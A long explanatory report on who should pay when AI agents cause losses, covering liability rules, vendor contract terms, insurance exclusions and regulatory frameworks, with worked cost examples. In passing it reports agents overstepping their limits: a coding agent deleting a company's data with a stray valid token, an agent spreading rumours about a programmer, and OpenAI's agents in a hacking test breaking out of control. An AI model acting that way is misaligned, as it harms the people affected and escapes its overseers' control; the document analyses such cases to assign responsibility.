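Herbosch proposes that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate should share the responsibility, and so should someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Herbosch's "users" include adopters, so the principle also applies to the shop.

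Developers may use vague warnings to pass on the cost of failures. A warning should shift responsibility to a shop only if it helps the shop prevent a failure, as "This agent may confuse cents with euros if a tool doesn't state the unit" does and "This agent may make mistakes" does not. In June 2026 a German court was similarly sceptical of shifting responsibility to users. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. A customer whose order disappears because of somebody else's complaint has had no warning and should bear none of the cost.

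### Shared liability

Most failures in the published incidents required more than one lapse. The PocketOS deletion, for example, depended on lapses by PocketOS, Cursor and Railway. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) says that harm typically comes from a combination of human behaviour, AI failures and inadequate oversight, and that the legal system has to select which contributions count.

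In the law-journal article *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that people harmed by an agent they never chose to deal with should have a claim against both the developer and the adopter. The developer of a complex system would be strictly liable. The adopter would be liable only if it was careless, and the law would expect more care from adopters with better information about the agent. Adopters could not recover damages from the developer for harm caused by their own carelessness.

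Sharing liability can also weaken companies' incentives, because each pays only part of a loss it could have prevented. Whether this happens depends on how the law divides the liability.

### Finding the cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply, pay for them. This is the idea behind Herbosch's argument about developers.

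Suppose a developer sells an AI booking agent to a car-rental company. There is a 10% chance that the agent will delete the bookings within a year, costing travellers €100,000 in total. The developer could block unapproved deletions for €2,000. The rental company could back up the bookings elsewhere every night for €500. The travellers can't do anything to prevent the losses.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
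|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 10% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Developer's only | €2,000 | 4% | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Rental company's only | €500 | 3% | €3,000 | €3,500 |
| Both | €2,500 | 0.5% | €500 | €3,000 |

If only one precaution were possible, it should be the rental company's. But it is best to have both, because adding the developer's precaution costs €2,000 and reduces the expected loss by €2,500.

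Suppose the two companies act separately and each minimises its own costs. If only the developer is liable, it adds its precaution, since €6,000 is less than €10,000. The rental company pays nothing for a loss, so it doesn't spend €500 on the nightly copy, and the total stays at €6,000. If only the rental company is liable, it makes the nightly copy and the developer does nothing, for a total of €3,500.

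Both companies take precautions if the developer is strictly liable but has a defence when the rental company was careless. Without a copy, the rental company has to bear the loss, which averages €4,000 even with the developer's precaution in place, so it spends the €500 on a copy. The developer then expects to pay €3,000 without its own precaution, or €2,500 with it, including the €500 for the precaution. It therefore takes the precaution, and the total cost falls to €3,000.

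Splitting every loss equally doesn't work here. The rental company would still make the copy, but the developer wouldn't spend €2,000 to save €1,250, its half of the €2,500 reduction. With a fixed split, both would take their precautions only if the developer's share were between 80% and about 86%. A court is unlikely to know enough about the costs and risks to find that range.

In theory, the companies could solve the problem themselves. A liable rental company could offer the developer €2,200 to add its precaution, and both would gain. The economist Ronald Coase argued that such bargains can make it matter less who is initially liable. Herbosch counters that experiments don't adequately support this theory and that AI's unpredictability makes such bargains harder. The rental company would have to know that the precaution exists and how well it works.

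### When one fix protects many customers

The developer's precaution looks expensive only because the example has one customer. If the €2,000 change protects 1,000 rental companies with the same risk, it costs €2 per company. The total cost per company is €4,002 with the developer's precaution alone, €3,500 with the nightly copy alone and €1,002 with both.

The rental company is still the cheapest single avoider, so a court that looked for one would choose it and could overlook the developer's change, which is worth far more than it costs. If all 1,000 companies keep copies, that change prevents about 25 losses a year. Paying for just one of those losses would cost the developer 50 times as much as the change.

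An equal split therefore works well in this case. The developer's half of the savings is €1.25 million a year, and each rental company still bears enough of the loss to have reason to keep a nightly copy. For faults that affect many customers, the exact split matters less than ensuring that the developer pays a real share, because it may pay nothing if each customer's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

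The same reasoning applies to a model developer that could train its model not to use stray passwords. But some precautions can't be built once and reused for every customer. If the developer has to adapt the block to each rental company's booking system, each adaptation may cost close to €2,000, and the original figures apply again.

### Strict liability or negligence?

American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. Under this test, a company is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In the example with one customer, the block costs €2,000 and would prevent an expected loss of €2,500, so leaving it out is negligent. A well-informed court could get both companies to act without strict liability.

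But the court has to know how much the block would have reduced the risk. If it wrongly believes the block cuts the risk from 3% to 1.5% instead of to 0.5%, the benefit looks like €1,500 and leaving the block out seems reasonable. Under strict liability with a defence, the developer makes this calculation itself, using its own test results. The court only has to decide whether the rental company should have kept a copy, which is much easier.

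The rules also differ in who bears the €500 of expected loss that remains when both companies are careful. Under negligence, the travellers bear it. The economist Steven Shavell showed that who bears this loss affects how much of a risky activity people undertake, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose the agent is worth €2,700 a year to the rental company. Under negligence, the two companies spend €2,500 on precautions and use the agent, although its full cost, including the travellers' losses, is €3,000. Under strict liability, they would also have to cover the €500, so they would not use it.

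These are good reasons for strict developer liability, but Weil's comparison with tigers fits some agents better than others. OpenAI's July hacking test was unusual and dangerous, and Hugging Face had no chance to refuse the risk. A refund agent that can pay out at most €500 a day is closer to ordinary shop equipment. For that kind of agent, it makes sense to limit strict liability to product defects, such as a wrong tool description, and to hold the adopter liable only if it was careless.

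Strict liability for AI makers would probably have to come from legislators. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose it under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

### Would strict liability slow useful releases?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, favoured a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025) replied to him in *The Case for AI Liability*.

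Strict liability would make agents more expensive, mostly because companies would have to pay for harm that other people already bear. In the example, it adds €500 a year to the developer's expected costs, which wouldn't stop anyone from buying an agent worth €10,000.

Herbosch offers a better version of the objection, which is that strict liability can deter agents that benefit people who never pay for them, such as future patients who gain from AI-assisted drug research. If the booking agent worth €2,700 to the rental company also brought €500 of benefits to others, it would be worth using despite its full cost of €3,000, but strict liability would keep it off the market. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost through subsidies or insurance schemes. Here, a subsidy of just over €300 would be enough, and the travellers would still get their compensation. A refund agent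 has few such benefits for outsiders, so its developer has a weak claim to a subsidy.

The worry about small developers is also partly justified. A firm with 100 rental companies as customers would face a €100,000 claim about every two years, even if everyone took both precautions. A large developer can absorb that, but a three-person firm may need insurance to survive.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with immunity for companies that adopt safeguards and with no-fault compensation. Immunity would give developers certainty, but the travellers would bear any losses the safeguards failed to prevent. A compensation fund could pay the travellers without a lawsuit, but it would do little to encourage precautions unless companies with more failures had to contribute more.

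### Is negligence too hard to prove?

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because it is hard to say what careful development requires. With AI, it is also hard to show whether a bad output came from careless work or from the ordinary imperfections of a good system.

The first problem should shrink as good practice becomes clearer. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *AI Agents & Liability* that technical research can already identify foreseeable harms and reasonable steps for developers to take. After the PocketOS incident, for example, a court could reasonably ask whether an agent developer had tested what its product does when it finds a stray password. Calo expects negligence law to encourage better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

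Proving that a particular lapse caused the loss is harder. Claimants must usually show that the lapse more likely than not caused it. Suppose a developer leaves out a precaution that would have cut the risk of a €100,000 loss from 10% to 7%. If the loss occurs, there is only a 30% chance that the precaution would have prevented it, so the claimant gets nothing. Under this rule, a developer could skip any precaution that reduces a risk by less than half without having to pay for the resulting losses.

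Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice cases, where courts multiply the harm by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. The claimant in the example would receive €30,000. This would give developers much better incentives, but somebody has to estimate the 10% and the 7%. The developer's own tests may be the only good evidence, so courts would need to be able to obtain them.

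Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence liability for companies that develop foundation models, but warns that it may make them less willing to investigate and disclose risks. Under negligence, a developer that never tested for a fault may hope to argue that it couldn't have foreseen it. Courts can limit this problem by asking what a careful developer would have discovered. Strict liability largely removes that excuse, because the developer has to pay whether or not it could have foreseen the fault, and finding the fault early saves it money.

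A negligence rule is workable for adopters, because their choices about permissions and backups are fairly easy to examine, but it is much less dependable against the developer of an opaque system.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what an agent does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are usually responsible for what they can control and foresee, but a manufacturer can't fully predict a machine whose behaviour comes from learning. Matthias concluded that blaming the manufacturer would be unfair, while the machine itself can't be held responsible.

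But a person doesn't have to predict the exact event to be responsible for it. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible if it bites a visitor, even though the zookeeper couldn't have known which one. Nobody at Cursor could have predicted the deletion at PocketOS in detail, but it was foreseeable that an agent with broad access might delete something important. Herbosch similarly argues that developers of today's AI can generally foresee the type of output, even if they can't foresee each one. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a white paper from Stanford's legal technology centre that also concludes that autonomy alone shouldn't create a responsibility gap.

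Matthias's argument is more convincing when everyone has been careful. In the rental example, an agent with both precautions still has a 0.5% chance of causing the loss in any year, and if it does, there may be nobody to blame. But the travellers have lost €100,000, and it's fair to ask the companies that profit from the agent to pay. Strict liability allows this without accusing them of wrongdoing.

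### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Giessler (2026) summarises how the philosopher Luciano Floridi applies a similar idea to AI. On this view, everyone is responsible, "just not enough", because the user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the agent but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour.

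According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* uses the term "responsibility cascade" for a related process, in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's work. The term belongs to a conceptual framework and does not measure how people or courts assign responsibility. It describes well how the people involved in the lamp refund might feel, since each did only a small part.

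But one party's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. If two employees both forget to lock the shop, neither is less careless because the other forgot too. A court can use the trace to see what each party did and consider each lapse separately, so being able to reconstruct events matters more than the number of companies involved. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists factors that courts already use and could guide them here: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent departed from its task.

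When agents from several companies combine without anyone having planned it, Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators choose among joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible. Proportional shares are fairer to the companies, but the injured person may not be fully compensated if one of them is bankrupt or nobody can establish its share. The presumption seems the most practical because it gives the injured person one company to claim against first. It also gives that company a strong reason to keep records, which could show that another agent was at fault.

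Britain's Automated Vehicles Act offers another model. According to the think tank interface, it shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. Copying this rule for AI agents would be a mistake, because a shop could make its agent more autonomous, and so escape liability, just by turning off the approval step. The developer should take on the extra liability only for uses in which it has declared the product safe without supervision.

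### Does the word "autonomous" launder blame?

For their September 2026 article, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked their panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed. Panelist Amit Shah, a chief executive, called "autonomous decision maker" a fiction that allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished autonomy in the engineering sense from autonomy in the moral or legal sense.

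The result shows that this view is common among the 21 people on an invited panel, but not that such governance fails. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought agents shouldn't count as autonomous decision makers in high-stakes matters, but that treating them that way might be fine elsewhere.

Chesterman's distinction resolves most of the disagreement. "Autonomous" is a useful word for an agent that works for hours without anyone checking it, and a company that avoids the word may underestimate the precautions it needs. The company starts laundering its responsibility when it uses this lack of supervision as an excuse. Its choice to let the agent work alone is a reason for it to pay more of the cost.

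### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting agents the way medieval English law sorted animals. They would sort agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). The table's examples come from Farrar and from an interview with Weinstock in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

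| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

The owner of an AI agent is responsible for the harm it causes, whether the agent is low-risk or dangerous, but dangerous agents need closer regulation. When an agent has no clear owner, the injured person has nobody obvious to sue. Weinstock expects more of these ownerless agents, partly because people will forget about agents that are still running, and partly because agents will give work to other agents through thousands of layers.

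The scheme helpfully separates how dangerous an agent is from who owns it, but it doesn't settle whether the "owner" is the developer or the adopter. The same refund agent poses little danger with a cap of €100 but much more with access to the shop's bank account. The developer builds the agent and the shop decides what it is allowed to do, so both may have to answer for any harm it causes.

Farrar presents OpenAI's July break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI clearly owned those agents. Under the traditional law on animals, the Future of Life Institute explains, someone who keeps a wolf as a pet is liable if it escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens, even if it had always been tame. The owner of a dangerous AI agent should likewise remain liable after losing control of it.

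For agents that have no identifiable owner, Weinstock mentions a form of legal personhood that would let people sue them. Suing an agent achieves little if it has no money, so somebody would first have to make it hold funds. Weinstock also makes a more practical suggestion, that a bank's website could refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner. Agents without owners could then do much less damage, because they couldn't reach the money.

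## How do contracts and insurance divide the losses?

Businesses often settle by contract who pays for a loss, before any court considers who should pay. A shop that signs up for a refund agent accepts terms that limit what the agent developer owes it if, say, the agent makes €30,000 of ineligible refunds in a weekend. The agent developer has usually accepted similar terms from the model developer. The law firm FKKS predicts that many of the first important disputes over agents may be between businesses and AI vendors, each trying to shift responsibility to the other.

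### Three vendors' terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers the coding agent Cursor.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anysphere (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None; it supplies the service "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | The service will substantially match its documentation |
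| Most the vendor will pay | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same | The same |
| Main exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Losses it won't pay for | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, and any loss of data, revenue or profits |
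| Outsiders' claims it will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. All three vendors will defend a customer if the agent's output infringes somebody's copyright, with some exceptions, but none promises to help if the agent cancels a stranger's order. Anthropic and Anysphere also apply their liability caps to claims for negligence and strict liability, so a customer can't avoid the cap by suing on those grounds.

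The vendors' terms leave supervision of agents to the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for their agents' actions and payments, and require them to provide "oversight appropriate to the task", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide where human review is needed. If a customer lets Cursor run code without confirmation, its maker, Anysphere, holds the customer "solely responsible" for the results, including lost data.

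Contracts can reasonably make customers responsible for permissions and backups, because customers control both. Review is much less dependable, as Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers showed. A shop can better meet a duty of "appropriate" oversight with refund caps and a 24-hour hold, which also provide evidence that it took the duty seriously.

A company in PocketOS's position that had signed Anysphere's agreement could argue that Cursor's guardrails didn't work as documented, which would break Anysphere's main promise about quality. But it couldn't recover the value of its lost data or revenue. Even showing gross negligence would remove only the cap on liability, not the exclusion of those losses. The company might recover the cost of repair work if a court counted that as a direct loss. All these terms apply only as far as the law allows, and courts in many countries refuse to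 enforce the harshest ones.

### What a year's fees would cover

Suppose the shop pays the agent developer €200 a month and loses €30,000 because of a fault in the agent. Even if the shop proves its case and no exclusion applies, it recovers at most €2,400 and bears the other €27,600.

The same fault might hit 1,000 shops at once, for a total loss of €30 million. If the agent developer spends a fifth of its €2.4 million revenue on the model, and the model caused the fault, the caps would divide the loss like this:

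| Party | Most it can recover from its supplier | Loss it bears | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 shops | €2,400,000 | €27,600,000 | 92% |
| Agent developer | €480,000 | €1,920,000 | 6.4% |
| Model developer | Nothing | €480,000 | 1.6% |

The party that could have corrected the model for everyone bears the smallest share.

Vendors have a good argument for capping their liability. A vendor that charges €200 a month doesn't know whether a customer could lose €500 or €5 million, but the customer can estimate this and limit the agent's access. Without a cap, the vendor would have to charge every customer for the risks of the most reckless one. Anysphere tells its smaller customers that it wouldn't offer them the service without these caps.

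The argument is weaker for faults that affect many customers. In the earlier example of 1,000 rental companies, a change by the developer prevented 25 losses of €100,000 each per year. If the developer owed only €2,400 for each loss, preventing all 25 would save it €60,000. It would still have a financial reason to make the change for €2,000, but not for €100,000, even though the change would prevent €2.5 million in losses. A cap set at several times the annual fees, or a separate, higher cap for faults in the product, would preserve more of the developer's incentive without exposing it to unlimited claims.

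### What an adopter can bargain for

FKKS suggests that adopters ask for indemnities against unauthorised actions by the agent and against malfunctions. Vendors, it expects, will respond with disclaimers, limits on damages and a requirement that a human stay involved. A large adopter could also ask for these terms:

| Demand | A useful version | The vendor's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to logs | A copy of every trace as the agent works | Traces can reveal how the product works |
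| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available | Running old models costs money |
| Reliability commitment | Fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 on agreed test cases, or the customer may leave with a refund | Results depend on the customer's own data and policy |
| Higher cap | Five times the annual fees | The price would have to rise |

The standard version of such a promise can be much less useful. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI notifies customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. A model that does everything it did before but gets refund amounts wrong slightly more often might not trigger the notice. Five days is also too short for a small shop to repeat thousands of tests and check the results by hand.

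Small adopters can rarely negotiate any of this. A lawyer could easily cost more than the €2,400 at stake under the cap, and a vendor with thousands of small customers has little reason to write a separate contract for one. Small adopters may also start with worse terms. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers without a master agreement, contain no promise that the product will match its documentation. They cap liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100 and allow Anysphere to change or withdraw the service without notice. Trial features can carry even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap the company's liability for test versions at $1,000 and provide no indemnity.

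A small shop benefits more from reducing its possible loss than from arguing about the liability cap. If its refund tool had a daily limit, the shop could probably survive a weekend of mistaken refunds even if it recovered nothing. A trade association could also negotiate one set of terms for hundreds of shops.

### People outside the contract

The customer whose desk order the agent cancelled never agreed to any cap on liability. FKKS points out that contracts between businesses and vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

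A contract can still determine who finally pays an outsider's claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build on its models, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to this promise. Suppose an agent developer builds a refund agent on an OpenAI model, and an injured person wins €100,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI could try to recover all of it from the agent developer, plus legal fees, whereas its own liability to that developer for a faulty model is normally capped at a year's fees. A court might not enforce the promise if OpenAI's carelessness caused the harm. But unless lawmakers restrict such clauses, smaller companies could still pay much of the bill under a law that makes model developers liable.

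### How insurance could reward reliability

Insurance lets a company exchange a small chance of a ruinous loss for a regular premium. It can also reward precautions with lower premiums. The rental company in the earlier example has a 10% chance each year of a €100,000 loss. An insurer that adds 20% to the expected loss for its costs and profit would charge it €12,000. A nightly backup cuts the risk to 3% and the premium to €3,600, so the company saves €8,400 in premiums by spending €500. If it also chose an agent that blocks unapproved deletions, the risk would fall to 0.5% and the premium to €600. Developers would then have a reason to make safer agents, because customers who used them would pay less for insurance.

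Insurance works only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. Otherwise it has to charge everyone the same, and careful companies may stop buying. Insured companies may also take less care, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers can respond by requiring an audit before they offer cover, excluding losses that occur while the approval step is off, and leaving the first few thousand euros of each loss to the insured company.

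### Exclusions for AI losses

Until recently, most insurers neither included nor excluded AI in their ordinary business policies, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this to the "silent cyber" of 20 years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and then selling separate cyber policies.

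In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any machine-learning model that can create content, including text and code. That definition would include the language model inside almost any agent. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) says more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

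Insurers and policyholders may disagree about what "arising out of" covers. Suppose a shop's agent drafts the assembly instructions for a desk, an employee rewrites half of them, and the desk collapses on a customer. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the shop that it arose out of the employee's editing. A trace showing whether the agent or the employee wrote the faulty step would help settle the dispute.

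These exclusions change little for a refund agent, however, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and a wrong refund causes only financial loss. Professional liability policies cover financial losses from faulty work, so exclusions in those policies matter more to software companies such as PocketOS. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that these exclusions are spreading too, and that most policyholders haven't checked their policies.

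In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if they see a problem. In September 2026, *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cited an industry report which found that most of insurers' exposure to agents was still in policies never designed for them. Many adopters may therefore still have some cover, but they can't assume they will keep it at the next renewal.

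Even without an exclusion, it may be unclear which policy applies. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, illustrates this with the PocketOS deletion. A cyber policy that pays for hacking might not cover it, because nobody attacked PocketOS and the agent's token was valid. According to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), the industry is still working out whether an autonomous agent fits the usual definition of an attacker. An adopter should ask its insurer for a written answer to a specific question, such as "If our agent wrongly refunds €30,000 and no hacker is involved, will you pay?"

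### New cover for agents

Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) reports that the insurer Beazley has added a clause to its cyber policy to clarify how it treats AI-related attacks. Because the clause concerns attacks, it may not cover a shop's losses when the shop's own agent makes a mistake.

Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has a plan that fits agents better. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that pays for the failures it misses has a strong reason to monitor well. But Harbor has just raised $10 million, and a fault that cost 1,000 customers $30,000 each would cost $30 million in total. It would need larger insurers to share the risk.

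AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines standards, audits and insurance. It covers reliability as well as security and safety. An agent developer that passes an outside audit can show the certificate to customers and insurers. Customers that can't afford to inspect an agent themselves could rely on the certificate instead. A company that both sets the standard and earns money from insurance has a reason to make the audit strict, because failures lead to claims. It also has a reason to make the audit easy, because more certificates bring more business. Insurers can justify lower premiums for certified agents only if those agents cause fewer losses, which will take years of claims to establish.

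### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Some people hope that insurers will reward safer AI agents, as fire insurers rewarded safer construction. To set accurate prices and demand the right precautions, insurers need data on past losses, losses that are mostly independent of one another, and the ability to inspect what they insure.

Lyons notes that there is little data on past AI losses. The data go out of date quickly, because last year's claims may involve models that are no longer in use. Insurers could rely partly on test results instead, but their experience with hacking may not help much. Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Her figure depends on what she counts as an incident, but the PocketOS case fits her finding, since a stronger password wouldn't have stopped an agent that already had a valid token.

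The independence of losses is a harder problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €30,000. It expects to pay €300,000 a year and charges €360,000 in premiums. If the losses are independent, about ten shops should claim each year, and 20 or more should claim in only about one year in 300. If all the losses instead come from one faulty model that every shop uses, the expected cost is still €300,000, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 shops claim at once. The insurer would then owe €30 million, more than 80 years of premiums.

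If an insurer's customers all use the same model, one fault can cause losses for many of them at once, so adding customers increases the insurer's risk. Spreading the risk across models is also hard, because most prominent agents rely on the same few. An insurer can limit its total payment for any one fault, but its customers would then have the least protection when a failure is most widespread. Excluding AI from coverage is a rational response to this risk, as Lyons argues, and it leaves the adopter with the loss.

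A shared fault also gives the insurer a strong reason to get it fixed. No single shop would pay €50,000 to have an expert test the agent, but an insurer facing a possible €30 million claim might. However, the insurer may not be able to run the test. Anysphere's master agreement forbids customers to probe the service and lets them share benchmark results with outsiders only if they include everything needed to repeat the tests. OpenAI's 2025 agreement offers customers a yearly copy of its audit reports, but those cover security, not how often an agent gets a refund wrong. An insurer would get better access by insuring the agent developer directly and making inspection a condition of cover.

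Insurers are most likely to succeed at regulating precautions that adopters control, such as backups, refund caps and narrow permissions. They can check these cheaply, and one shop's missing backup doesn't cause losses at other shops. Insurers have much less influence over model developers. Companies buy insurance against losses they might have to pay, so a model developer whose contracts limit its liability to a year's fees has little reason to pay more for a policy that covers its customers' losses.

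## What should policymakers require?

People can sue model developers, over whom insurers have little influence, but only after an agent has caused damage, and many who lose money never sue. Policymakers can instead set rules in advance. Whether they should depends on how much they know about agents and how poorly the threat of lawsuits works.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four considerations: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

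*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts the first three into a formal model. A company spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that fears only a lawsuit minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that somebody sues and *y* is the value of the company's assets. Suppose a fault in a refund agent would cost 1,000 shops €30 million in total. The agent developer has assets of €2 million and a 50% chance of facing a claim, so it expects to lose only €1 million if the fault occurs. A €100,000 test would cut the yearly chance of the fault from 2% to 1%. That would prevent €300,000 of expected losses but save the developer only €10,000, so the developer skips the test.

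A regulator could require agents to meet a reliability standard. But the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so in Shavell's model it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average risk. A rule that every refund agent must complete 3,000 test runs without a failure would be too strict for an agent limited to €10 refunds and far too weak for one that can pay out €4,000.

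Shavell finds that it is usually best to combine regulation and liability. The required minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of a lawsuit leads riskier companies to do more than the minimum. But if companies are so unlikely to pay damages that liability hardly affects them, the minimum has to be as high as it would be under regulation alone.

Two of the conditions for regulation clearly apply to agents. First, many agent developers are too small to pay for a fault that affects all their customers, and contracts that cap liability at a year's fees similarly limit what large ones pay. Second, lawsuits are unlikely when each person loses little, the loss is purely financial, or nobody can trace the cause.

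Knowledge is a weaker argument for regulation, because OpenAI knows more about its models than any agency does, and the shop knows more about its refunds. But an agency that received reports from every developer could learn things no single company knows, such as how often agents use passwords they happen to find. For ordinary agents, lawsuits also cost less to run than inspections, because courts only deal with failures that occur, while inspectors have to check careful companies too.

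These conditions support modest minimum duties, in addition to liability, for agents that can move money or delete data. They support much stricter rules for tests like OpenAI's, where the possible harm is larger and the people at risk have no contract with the company.

Rules can also help the companies that must follow them. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages useful businesses. In their view, a company that meets a safety standard should be immune from suit in some situations. Immunity would be premature for AI agents because, without agreed measures of reliability, an agent could meet the standard and still fail often. A court could instead treat compliance as evidence of care that the injured person can rebut.

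### Five approaches compared

| | Legal force | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations that put agents to work | Version 1.5, last updated in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Mainly developers and adopters of AI for high-risk uses | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Companies that build agents or connect them to other systems | Launched in February 2026 |
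| US AI AGENT Act | Binding if passed | Suppliers of consumers' agents, and large online platforms | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to a Senate committee |
| China's guidelines on agents | Government policy | The agent industry and the agencies that oversee it | Issued in May 2026 |

### Singapore's voluntary framework

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Its author, IMDA, revised it four months later after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four parts:

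- **Limiting risks at the start.** An organisation considers how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could reverse it. It then restricts the agent's tools and ties the agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.
- **Making people accountable.** Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams test them and security teams look for weaknesses. Contracts set out what suppliers must do. People approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, and the organisation tracks how often they refuse and how quickly they answer.
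- **Technical controls.** Hard limits in software are preferable to written instructions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it. The organisation tests whole tasks repeatedly, introduces agents gradually and reviews changes according to their risk.
- **Helping users act responsibly.** Customers learn that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees learn how agents fail and keep practising the work themselves.

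Under this framework, Marta's two-second approval would count as a warning sign about the shop's review process.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of request to its IT department by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The shop could sort refunds the same way.

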